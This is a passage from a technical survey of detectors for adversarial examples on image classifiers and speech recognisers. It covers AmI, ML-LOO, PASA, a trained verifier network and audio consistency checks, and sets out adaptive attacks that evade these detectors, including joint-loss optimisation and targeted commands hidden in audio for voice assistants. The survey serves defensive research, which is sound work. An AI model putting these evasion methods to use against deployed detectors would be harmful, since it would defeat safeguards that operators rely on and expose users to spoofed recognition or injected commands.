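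Most of the detection comes from weakening, which includes the trimming and stretching. Strengthening alone caught almost every L2 example but only 8% to 19% of the patches and glasses. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why. A possible answer is that patterned glasses are a visible feature and lie directly over the eyes, so strengthening the eye neurons may reinforce the wrong label. None of these versions strengthens a random set of neurons of the same size, which would have tested whether the facial features matter for detection.

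All seven attacks were static, and none of the three published reviews asks about an adaptive one.

### Carlini's reply

The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) consists of the word "No." The AmI paper gave no limit on distortion, so Carlini asked Tao and colleagues, who said they had meant an L-infinity limit of 0.01. That is about a third of the usual 8/255, and the smaller limit makes an attack harder.

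Carlini's attack chose a wrong identity at random and made a high-confidence adversarial example for it, using only the original network. He then checked whether the steered copy gave the same wrong identity, and started again if it didn't. The attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate on the resulting images was 0%, lower than its false positive rate on clean images.

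The first of his two changes to the original tests was to the confidence of the wrong label. The steered copy has the same weights as the original network and somewhat different neuron values, so it shifts the gap between two identities by a limited amount. Suppose steering reduces the wrong identity's lead by 3 on the logit scale. If the attack stopped at a lead of 1, the copy gives a different name and AmI flags the image. If the attack continued to a lead of 12, the wrong identity still leads by 9 in the copy, and the two networks agree. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner had already proposed high-confidence examples as a simple test of whether attacks transfer between models, and Sharma and Chen had used them to evade feature squeezing.

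The second change let the attacker try again with another identity. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition can use any wrong name, and VGG-Face has more than 2,500 to choose from. Retrying mattered a good deal because high confidence alone rarely got an image past AmI within the 0.01 limit. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that each one succeeded only about 3% of the time.

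The 0% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can check each image against AmI before using it. Anyone with the released code can do that privately and submit only an image that works. An attacker who had to test on the live system would typically trigger a couple of dozen alarms before succeeding. Someone who knew nothing of AmI and submitted a single high-confidence image would usually be caught.

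Carlini expected that attacking both networks at once would be far more efficient, but he didn't try it. One reason he gives is that AmI was written in Caffe, an older software framework that he preferred not to use. The attack would add the steered copy's loss to the original network's, as He and colleagues did with the ensemble of specialists. Adding the copy should be easy, because steering only rescales and stretches values, and gradients pass through both operations.

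### Does another setting rescue AmI?

Four years later, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) repeated both sets of experiments in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* and defended AmI. They objected that Carlini had counted only the attacks that AmI missed, and they found that with a different value of $\beta$, AmI caught the examples that had evaded it.

Their first problem was reproducing the original figures. With the published code and the default $\beta$ of 60, detection rates were much lower than Tao and colleagues had reported. Matching them required a separate value of $\beta$ for nearly every attack.

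| Attack | Reported | At $\beta = 60$ | Value of $\beta$ that matches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next identity | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next identity | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that the original results came from tuning $\beta$. It isn't proof, because anyone who can adjust a parameter for each attack can usually reach a chosen detection rate. But it shows that the rate depends heavily on $\beta$. If AmI needs a different setting for each attack, the operator has to know which attack is coming, and we can't tell from the 9.91% false positive rate how many clean images each setting would reject.

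The objection about missed attacks has some merit, because a complete evaluation would also report how often AmI catches an ordinary attempt, and Carlini gives only the median number of tries. For security, though, the missed attacks are the ones that matter, because an attacker who can discard failures privately is not harmed by the attempts AmI would have caught.

Ma and colleagues generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code. They then reran AmI at $\beta = 5$ on the adversarial examples it had missed at $\beta = 60$. AmI flagged all of them, which they described as a detection rate of 100%, though the output they printed covers four examples.

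The strengthening formula suggests other effects of setting $\beta = 5$. The next table shows how much AmI multiplies a witness neuron's value, depending on how far the value is above the minimum.

| Distance above the minimum | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 8$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1.30 | 1.86 | 2.01 |

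These changes compound from layer to layer, so a copy with $\beta = 5$ is much more distorted and should disagree with the original network on clean faces too.

Ma and Ye (2025) later settled the matter in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They sorted the images by whether each network identified the person correctly and published the counts.

| Original network | Steered copy | AmI | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
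|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| right | wrong | flags | 10 | 4,948 |
| wrong | right | flags | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | same wrong person | accepts | 3 | 0 |
| wrong | another wrong person | flags | 6 | 1,320 |

Most of these images had failed to fool the original network, and Ma and Ye count such images as benign. AmI at $\beta = 5$ flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 benign images, a false positive rate of 92%, compared with 0.2% at $\beta = 60$. The steered copy with $\beta = 5$ identified the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images, or 6.5%. Its predictions differed from the original network's on adversarial examples because they differed on nearly all images.

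The benign images had been through an attack, so they may be more fragile than untouched photographs, and the false positive rate on ordinary photographs could be lower than 92%. The two columns also cover different sets of images. Changing $\beta$ doesn't affect the original network, yet the number of images that fooled it rises from 13 to 1,320, probably because the first column leaves out 2,441 images. Neither point makes $\beta = 5$ a usable setting. Ma and Ye present the 100% detection rate again, this time for three examples, but don't calculate the false positive rate that their counts imply.

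They call for evaluations that include false positives, but they wrongly fault Tao and colleagues for testing only on adversarial examples. The original paper reported false positive rates on two face datasets.

Ma and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack on the new setting. The missed examples came from an attacker who had searched until the copy with $\beta = 60$ agreed with the original network. Changing $\beta$ afterwards tests the defence only on examples made for the old value, and an attacker who knew the new one would repeat the search. The distorted copy might make this easier, because it already gives a wrong name for most faces. An attacker could choose that name as the target and would then mainly have to change the original network's answer.

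Ma and Ye also found that, at any setting, AmI's verdicts can change with the operating system and software framework. In one case, the original network mistook person 1997 for person 32 on three systems. The steered copy gave person 845 on Windows, 722 on a Mac and 32 on Linux, so AmI missed the attack only on Linux. Ma and Ye suggest that the versions of VGG-Face supplied for the two frameworks differ slightly. An operator would have to recheck both error rates after moving the detector to another machine.

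### Detectors that examine explanations

AmI uses an interpretation of the network to build a second model. Other detectors compute an explanation of each prediction and check it for anything unusual. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the label.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, computed attributions by leaving out one pixel value at a time. The score for value $i$ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when that value is set to zero:

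$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image without value $i$. On CIFAR-10, the scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones. Yang and colleagues measured the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flagged an image when this range was too wide.

Like feature squeezing, this test has trouble when the model assigns a wrong label with high confidence, because removing one value then hardly changes the probability and the scores cluster near zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version fails on such examples.

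To address this, ML-LOO computes the same scores for neurons in the middle layers, on the theory that uncertainty remains there even when the final answer is confident. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images combines the spreads from the different neurons. Against static attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with false positives at 5%, ML-LOO caught 98% of C&W and PGD examples and 99% of FGSM examples.

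The results were less reassuring when the attack's confidence varied. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on C&W examples with $\kappa$ drawn at random between 1 and 29. They chose this range so that the network would be about as confident on adversarial images as on clean ones. They then tested the detector at three confidence levels.

| C&W examples | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives |
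|---|---|---|
| Low confidence ($\kappa = 0$) | 71.1% | 21% |
| Mixed ($\kappa$ from 1 to 29) | 84.0% | 42% |
| High confidence ($\kappa = 50$) | 98.8% | 94% |

ML-LOO did better than three competing detectors at every level, but an attacker who only matched the confidence of clean images evaded it more than half the time. Yang and colleagues did not attack the detector itself.

The spread of the scores isn't a stable signal either. *SoK* (2022), a study of explanations in security, set thresholds on the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and found that adversarial images had unusually high values on MNIST but unusually low ones on CIFAR-10. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of ML-LOO that needs no adversarial examples for training. Its average AUC was 90% on MNIST but only 51% and 61% on two CIFAR-10 networks. This version used a different attribution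 method and left out the middle layers, so the comparison doesn't overturn the original results, but it suggests that they depended on those layers and on training with known attacks.

Other designs use explanations differently. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) hides the pixels with the highest attribution scores, a few at a time, and checks whether the label changes. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) trains detectors on the gradients of the class scores. It argues that attackers limit how much the pixels change but not how much the gradients change, so the gradients may reveal the attack. This is true of the standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about the detector can limit the change in the gradients too.

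### Can an attacker optimise the explanation too?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, had already designed an attack that does this. It looks for an image that gets the wrong label $t$ and also produces an explanation $m$ of the attacker's choosing, such as the one for the clean image:

$$\text{minimise } \; \ell(f(x'), t) + \lambda \, \| g(x') - m \|_2^2 \quad \text{with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

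Here $g(x')$ is the explanation and $\lambda$ balances the two aims. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to four types of explanation and report that it could control the label and the explanation together.

A naive version of the attack often fails. Many explanations are themselves gradients, so the attack needs the gradient of a gradient. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so in networks built from them this second gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ReLU's gradient with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. An evaluator who skipped this step could easily conclude that the explanation resists manipulation.

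They attribute the vulnerability to a gap between explanation and prediction. An explanation describes only part of how the classifier reaches its answer, so an attacker can change the answer while keeping the explanation much the same. They also found that images made to fool one type of explanation seldom fool another, and suggest using several types together. But a low transfer rate is little evidence of how this defence would fare against an attacker who optimises against all of them at once, as the experiments with multiple models showed.

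The best case for explanations comes from PASA, which Bhusal and colleagues did test against an adaptive attack. PASA adds noise to an image and measures two changes, one in the logits and one in an attribution computed by integrated gradients. This method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image $u$ to the actual image:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u + a(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, da$$

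The pixel scores sum to $F(x) - F(u)$, the difference in the class score between the two images. For a network with a single layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive that noise changes the attribution roughly in proportion to how much it changes the output, so the explanation would add little information to the prediction. In deeper networks the two measures differ more, and on ImageNet combining them clearly beat using either one alone.

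Bhusal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a PGD limit of 0.1. PASA's AUC was 98% against the static attack, 75% when the attacker also targeted the attribution, 76% when the attacker targeted the logits, and 69% with both targets. The full attack took 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065. Its attributions still differed noticeably from the clean ones, with an average overlap of 43% when the attacker targeted only the attribution. Bhusal and colleagues argue that keeping the wrong label conflicts with restoring the clean image's attribution.

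Their attack caused much of that conflict by trying to match the logits and attributions of the original image, for which the correct class has the highest logit, while also trying to produce a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided this problem against the log-odds test by matching the logits of a clean image from the target class. An attacker could do the same with attributions, because PASA has no access to the original image and can only check whether the response to noise looks normal. The 69% therefore probably overestimates how well PASA would do against a better attack.

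PASA also detects smaller changes poorly. Its AUC was 59% against a static L2 version of PGD with a limit of about 0.25, even though the attacker did not try to control the explanation.

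## A second network trained to check the first

In model mutation testing and AmI, the second network is an altered copy of the first and is not trained to withstand attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network, the verifier, to withstand them. The verifier learns from examples made to fool both it and the classifier, which labels the image and stays fixed. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label.

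### The score and its thresholds

If $\hat y(x)$ is the classifier's label for image $x$ and $p_g$ is the verifier's probability vector, the score is

$$A(x) = 1 - p_g\big(\hat y(x) \mid x\big)$$

Suppose the classifier labels an image "truck", while the verifier gives "truck" 30% and "frog" 60%. The score is 0.7.

Each class has its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the scores for clean images that the classifier assigned to that class. This keeps false alarms near 5% even if the verifier is less sure about some classes than others. If the threshold for "truck" is 0.8, the image in the example passes, although the verifier's first choice is "frog".

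### Making examples that fool both networks

The verifier starts as an exact copy of the trained classifier. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose a wrong class $r$ and run seven steps of PGD, with the usual limit of 8/255, to find an altered image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\, G(u, r)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the verifier, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy training loss for the stated label. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label $r$, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label.

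The third term makes the image resemble a genuine member of class $r$ inside the classifier. For each class, the researchers compare neuron values in the late layers for clean images and for successful attacks aimed at that class. They keep up to 256 values that best separate the two groups, and call the typical clean pattern of these values the class's activation signature. $G$ is small when an image matches the signature of $r$ about as well as clean images do and is as distinct from the other classes as they are. The signatures are used only during training, so checking an image takes one pass through each network.

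The verifier then learns from the clean image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$ by minimising a loss with three parts:

$$\ell(g(x), y) + 1.5\, \ell(g(\tilde x), y) + 0.5\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_f(x) \,\|\, p_g(x)\big)$$

The first part rewards the verifier for labelling the clean image correctly, and the second rewards it for labelling the altered image correctly. The third, called distillation, penalises the verifier when its probabilities for the clean image differ from the classifier's.

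### Results under adaptive attack

In the tests, the attacker knew both networks and the rejection rule, and optimised jointly for a chosen wrong label and a low score. Each test used 1,000 examples that had fooled the classifier, 100 for each target class. The table gives the bypass rate, averaged over three training runs. STL-10 is a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, refined | C&W-style, L2 |
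|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Here the researchers refined its results with PGD against the detector. The detector's false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. At a stricter rate of 1%, it caught only 21.5% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10.

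PGD and the other two L-infinity attacks all follow gradients within the same limit and try to lower the same score, so their similar results are better evidence that the search was thorough than that the verifier learned something general. Vashagh and Razavi-Far draw the second conclusion because they trained the verifier on PGD alone. The agreement between attacks makes the 57% figure more believable than many figures from a designer's own attack. It is still likely to be a lower bound, because each example had a fixed target class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep one that passes.

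The L2 results may reflect the size of the changes allowed as well as a failure to generalise to another kind of change. The L2 limit of 3.0 allows an average change of about 14 levels out of 255 per colour value on a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, well above the 8 levels that the L-infinity attacks could use. A full-size STL-10 image has nine times as many pixels, so the same limit allows only about 5 levels. This would explain why the L2 attack did so well on the two sets of small images and worst on the larger ones. The usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the 95.6% figure doesn't measure how the verifier would handle small L2 changes.

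Four simpler detectors did far worse when the researchers attacked each one directly. Two use the classifier's outputs, one taking its highest probability and the other an "energy" score computed from all the logits. The other two look for unusual values in the classifier's inner layers. Attacks bypassed each of the four 98% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 97% of the time on the other datasets. None of them includes a network trained against attacks, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a second network from that of the training.

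### Where the protection comes from

In one run of a CIFAR-10 ablation, the full method had an AUC of 81.66% (79.10% averaged over three runs) and a bypass rate of 53.8% under adaptive PGD. Without adaptive training, the AUC fell to 0.98%, far worse than guessing, and the bypass rate rose to 99.8%.

Adding a second network therefore gave no protection by itself here. The result is a little narrower than it sounds, because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and distillation keeps it close to the original, so without adaptive training the two probably remain much alike. Two independently trained networks would differ more, although attacks that target both at once have usually needed little extra distortion.

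The activation signatures made detection worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the signatures' weight to zero, the average AUC under PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10, and the bypass rate fell from 57% to 51%. On SVHN, the AUC rose from 80.5% to 85.5%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, mainly on CIFAR-10.

The training attack is a likely reason. It tries to match the signatures, although an attacker gains nothing by doing so because the detector never checks them. Matching them uses up part of the permitted change and leaves less for fooling the verifier. The verifier then trains on weaker examples, which generally reduce clean accuracy less but also add less robustness.

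### Is the verifier just an adversarially trained classifier?

The verifier's training closely resembles standard adversarial training, since it rewards the correct label on attacked images. The classifier is easy to fool because it has no training against attacks. Once it confidently predicts the wrong label, the first term of the training attack hardly changes, and the remaining steps mainly target the verifier.

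The verifier is also less accurate on clean images, as adversarially trained models usually are. It was right on 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the classifier was right on 93.4% of the same images, a gap of 7.7 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 points.

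The verifier rejected only about 43% of the PGD examples, which is harder to explain. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained network of the same design, ResNet-18, still labelled 50.45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack with the same 8/255 limit. Giving the correct label should be harder than rejecting a wrong one, though the comparison is rough because the verifier trained on only half of the training images.

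The threshold probably accounts for much of the difference. Because the two networks' accuracies differ by 7.7 points, their labels must differ on at least 7.7% of clean images. The detector rejects only 5.6% of clean images, so it must accept at least 2% of them even though the verifier ranks a different label first. An attacker can exploit this tolerance, because an adversarial image can pass even when the verifier ranks the correct class first, as long as the wrong class gets enough probability. Feature squeezing had the same problem with median smoothing.

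The pair is more accurate on clean images than a single adversarially trained network. It keeps the classifier's 93% accuracy but rejects 5.6% of clean images. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what adversarial training can achieve alone, and the best adversarially trained models have improved a great deal. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
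|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the original images only | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| The same, guided by a diffusion model's features | 89.2% | 57.7% |
| Diffusion features and 50 million synthetic images | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| Larger network, 500 million training samples | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with small variations filtered out | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The first three rows come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can supply extra training images and useful internal features. The network in the fourth row, the strongest of these from adversarial training alone, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues,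 2024) raised that network's score by suppressing small variations around each feature's average value. Bunzel lists the result as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard.

Any of the last three networks would presumably make a much better verifier than the ResNet-18. But each is about as accurate on clean images as the classifier it would check, so the operator could use it as the classifier instead. A separate verifier makes most sense when the operator can't replace the existing classifier or doesn't have the compute to train a network like these. Training the fourth network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

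More computing power won't remove the problem entirely. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, based on how it grew with model size and data. They also had three people label the 2,629 adversarial images that fooled their best model, and estimate that people would get about 90% of the whole test set right. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made the picture look like something else. A verifier that accepts the new label for such an image makes the same mistake a person would.

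### Rejection with one robust network

A robust network can also check its own predictions. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a single network, and its two "heads" are the techniques of rejection and transduction. The system runs PGD on the incoming image and rejects it if a small further change can alter the label. Adversarial training makes this test harder to evade because it pushes the decision boundary away from clean images, so an attacker with a fixed perturbation limit may be able to cross the boundary but not get far beyond it.

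Palumbo and colleagues attacked the test with a loss that rewards both a wrong label and distance from the boundary. They counted a rejected adversarial image as a success for the defender and a rejected clean image as an error. The next table compares rejection with ordinary adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | No rejection, limit 8/255 | No rejection, limit 4/255 | With rejection, limit 8/255 |
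|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

With rejection, each network withstood changes of 8/255 about as well as it withstood changes of 4/255 without rejection, which is the gain that a proof linking detection to classification allows. The improvement at 8/255 is 9 to 17 points, but the 17 is probably too high, because 42.9% is low for adversarial training with a network of that size.

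In the second technique, transduction, the defender retrains the network on the incoming images, without their labels, before classifying them. With both techniques, the larger network reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit seems to come from rejection. In the paper's first version, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a smaller network scored 73.9% with both techniques, 72.5% with rejection alone, and 51.6% with transduction alone.

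The 81.6% comes from a test that was easier for the defender than the verifier's test. The attacker had to submit the altered images before the defender trained the final network with random choices the attacker couldn't see. The attacker could only simulate that training several times and look for images that fooled all the simulated networks. The defender also has to retrain for every batch, so the method only suits jobs where many images can wait.

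### Other consistency checks with adaptive tests

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistency between the layers of one network and combines two scores. Its main adaptive test uses Orthogonal PGD, an attack designed to make progress against the detector without undoing progress against the classifier. At a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the system withstood 33.7% of attacks, compared with about 17% with either score alone. If the detector may reject half of all clean images, the figure rises to 80.8%. But at that setting, ordinary PGD aimed at the combined score lowered it to 68.5%, so Orthogonal PGD was not the strongest attack available, and the 33.7% is probably too high as well.

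*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a detector that checks whether models performing different tasks on the same image give compatible outputs. The AUC fell as the attacker put more weight on keeping the outputs consistent, but it was still 95% when that weight was 0.995. However, the attack minimised a weighted sum of its two goals, and the noise detector of Yu and colleagues had also looked robust against that kind of objective.

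## Speech recognisers and language models

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so two predictions either match or don't. A speech recogniser outputs a sentence, and two reasonable transcripts of the same recording often differ by a letter or a word. A detector for speech therefore has to measure how far apart two texts are and decide how much difference is normal. This is harder with language models, because two good answers to the same question may have few words in common.

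The usual measures for transcripts count edits. If turning one text into the other takes $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions of words, and the reference text has $N$ words, the word error rate is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate counts characters instead of words. Suppose one transcript reads "then good bye said the rats" and another has "raps" in place of "rats". The word error rate is 17% (one word in six), but the character error rate is only 4% (one character in 27, counting spaces).

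Most attacks on recognisers are targeted. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack typically causes only misspellings, whereas a targeted one can make a voice assistant carry out a command that nobody spoke. Carlini and Wagner published the standard targeted attack in 2018. It adjusts the waveform to raise the probability that the recogniser assigns to the attacker's phrase, and it succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser.

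### Half the recording against the whole

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that needs only one recogniser and does not alter the sound. It transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes the first part separately, and compares the second transcript with an equal length from the start of the first. Cutting a clean recording should hardly affect the transcript of what remains, because the words are in the sound. An attacker tunes the changes to the full recording, and the recogniser chooses each letter using the sound before and after it, so a cut may destroy the effect.

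In one of their examples, the recogniser transcribed an attacked recording as "this is an adversarial example", but transcribed its first half alone as "thes on adequate". All three words differ from the first three of the full transcript, so the word error rate is 100%.

When recordings were cut at the halfway point, the detector reached an AUC of 93.6% on Common Voice and 93.0% on LibriSpeech, two public collections of English speech. Cutting at four fifths and counting characters raised the best AUC to 96.9%. All of these results are for static attacks, which were not adapted to the detector.

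Yang and colleagues then tried several adaptive attacks. Altering only the first part of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately and then joining them never worked. A third attack, which added the loss for the full recording to the loss for the cut version, did better. The table shows the AUC against this third attack when the detector uses word error rate.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the detector made | AUC |
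|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 60.7% |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 95.7% |
| 1/2 | random, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 88.9% |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | random, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 78.5% |

In the first row, the fixed detector does little better than chance. Yang and colleagues relied on the random version, which they judged robust in all cases. But its AUC had fallen by ten points when the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one, and the attack on dropout had worked in much the same way.

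Tramèr and colleagues broke this detector along with twelve other defences. They suspected an error in the original tests because the attacks had failed even with no limit on distortion, which would have allowed them to drown out the original speech.

Their own attack used the same two losses:

$$L(x') = \ell(f(x'), t) + \ell(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $f$ is the recogniser, $t$ is the target phrase and $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the cut recording. The difficulty is choosing $t_{\text{pre}}$, the text that the cut recording should produce. They used the beginning of the target phrase, matched in length to the cut recording's current transcript. Using the beginning of the current full transcript would have made the two losses conflict, because that transcript keeps changing during the attack.

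Tramèr and colleagues optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters together, and the results also held for cuts in between. Every recording produced the target phrase and passed the randomised detector. The median L-infinity distortion was 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels, compared with 41 without the detector. Yang and colleagues had therefore found roughly the right attack, and their low success rates probably came from details of how they ran it. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm which details were responsible because the attack code was never released.

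### Transforming the sound

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, applied the idea behind feature squeezing to sound. Their detector transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. They tested five transformations:

- Quantisation rounds each sample of the waveform to 6 bits.
- Downsampling discards samples and fills the gaps by interpolation.
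- Filtering weakens very high and very low frequencies.
- Mel inversion reduces the sound to the strength of 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, and rebuilds a waveform from them. It discards the phase, which records how the sound waves line up in time, and has to estimate it again.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each short stretch of speech by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through the filter.

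All five worked well against static attacks on 100 recordings. AUCs were 99% or 100% for two standard targeted attacks, and 93% to 100% for a third designed to survive being played aloud in a room. They were lower, at 91% to 97%, for an untargeted attack that adds the same noise to every recording. This attack garbles the speech without replacing it with a particular phrase, so the transformation has less to undo.

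The adaptive attack again summed two losses, one for the original sound and one for the transformed sound, both aimed at the same phrase. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation and filtering the attack applied the transformation when computing the transcript but ignored it when computing the gradient. This shortcut failed for Mel inversion and LPC, so Hussain and colleagues had to write differentiable versions of both. The next table gives the average maximum change to any sample, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767.

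| Transformation | Maximum change | Loudness relative to speech | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45 dB | |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 45% |
| Quantisation | 215 | −37 dB | 11% |
| Downsampling | 342 | −33 dB | 31% |
| LPC | 500 | −29 dB | 94% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29 dB | 97% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −17 dB | 21% |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15 dB | 48% |

The attack defeated the three simpler transformations with changes quieter than the background noise of a quiet room, which is about 31 dB below a person talking. To defeat Mel inversion and LPC, it needed more than 25 times the distortion that fooled an undefended recogniser, and the changes were clearly audible.

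That would make these two transformations far more effective than anything similar for images. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack because the altered sound has to produce the right letter at every moment, both before and after the transformation. The result for temporal dependency doesn't fit this explanation well, because the attack on it also had to control several transcripts at once, yet needed only 12% more distortion. The transformations themselves may matter more. Mel inversion and LPC rebuild the waveform from a rough description of the speech, so a change survives only if it alters that description.

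The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. With changes limited to 500, it produced the exact target phrase on the original sound only 34% of the time for Mel inversion and 43% for LPC, although a change of 81 is enough when the attacker can ignore the detector. The second loss was evidently interfering with the first. Both losses had the same fixed weight, and the attack stopped after 5,000 steps. The AUCs of 94% and 97% therefore include many recordings on which the attack had not fooled the recogniser. An attack that first produced the phrase and then worked on the transformed version might need a change much smaller than 2,000.

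### Comparing several recognisers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows a technique from aircraft software, in which independent teams each write a version of the same program so that one fault is unlikely to affect them all. Its detector, MVP-EARS, gives each recording to DeepSpeech and three other recognisers: a slightly later version of DeepSpeech, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.

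Different recognisers may spell the same sound differently, so the detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation. It then compares DeepSpeech's code with each of the others by Jaro-Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for texts that share characters in roughly the same places, especially at the start. A support vector machine trained on clean and attacked recordings uses the three similarities to classify the recording as clean or attacked.

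In one case, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and the attack made DeepSpeech transcribe it as "a sight for sore eyes". The later version of DeepSpeech transcribed the altered audio as "I wish you live", and both commercial services transcribed it correctly.

On 2,400 clean and 2,400 attacked recordings, the detector was 99.88% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. With the later version of DeepSpeech alone, accuracy was still 99.56%. But the second recogniser has to be good. Accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on clean speech.

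Every attack in this test targeted only DeepSpeech. To prepare for attacks that fool more than one recogniser, Zeng and colleagues simulated the similarity scores such attacks would produce, without generating any audio. For an attack that also fooled Google's service, for example, they drew that service's score from clean recordings. A detector trained only on the real attacks caught 30% to 65% of the simulated attacks that fooled DeepSpeech and two of the other three recognisers. Training on the simulated attacks raised accuracy on them to 97.2%, with 3.5% false positives.

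The simulation always leaves one recogniser unfooled. If an attack fooled all four, its scores would look just like those of clean speech, so a detector trained on scores could not tell the two apart. Zeng and colleagues thought such attacks would be difficult, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future.

Their evidence was that they had tried to fool two recognisers and failed. But they had attacked one recogniser and then used the result as the starting point for an attack on the other, and the second attack overwrote the first. They didn't add the two losses and optimise for both together, as He and colleagues had done with image classifiers. There is no obvious obstacle to doing this with two versions of DeepSpeech, whose weights are public. The commercial services are harder to attack because the attacker can't compute their gradients, but Hussain and colleagues describe a 2020 attack,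 Devil's Whisper, that used substitute models to hide commands in music and got 98% of its target commands past popular voice assistants.

### Do audio examples transfer?

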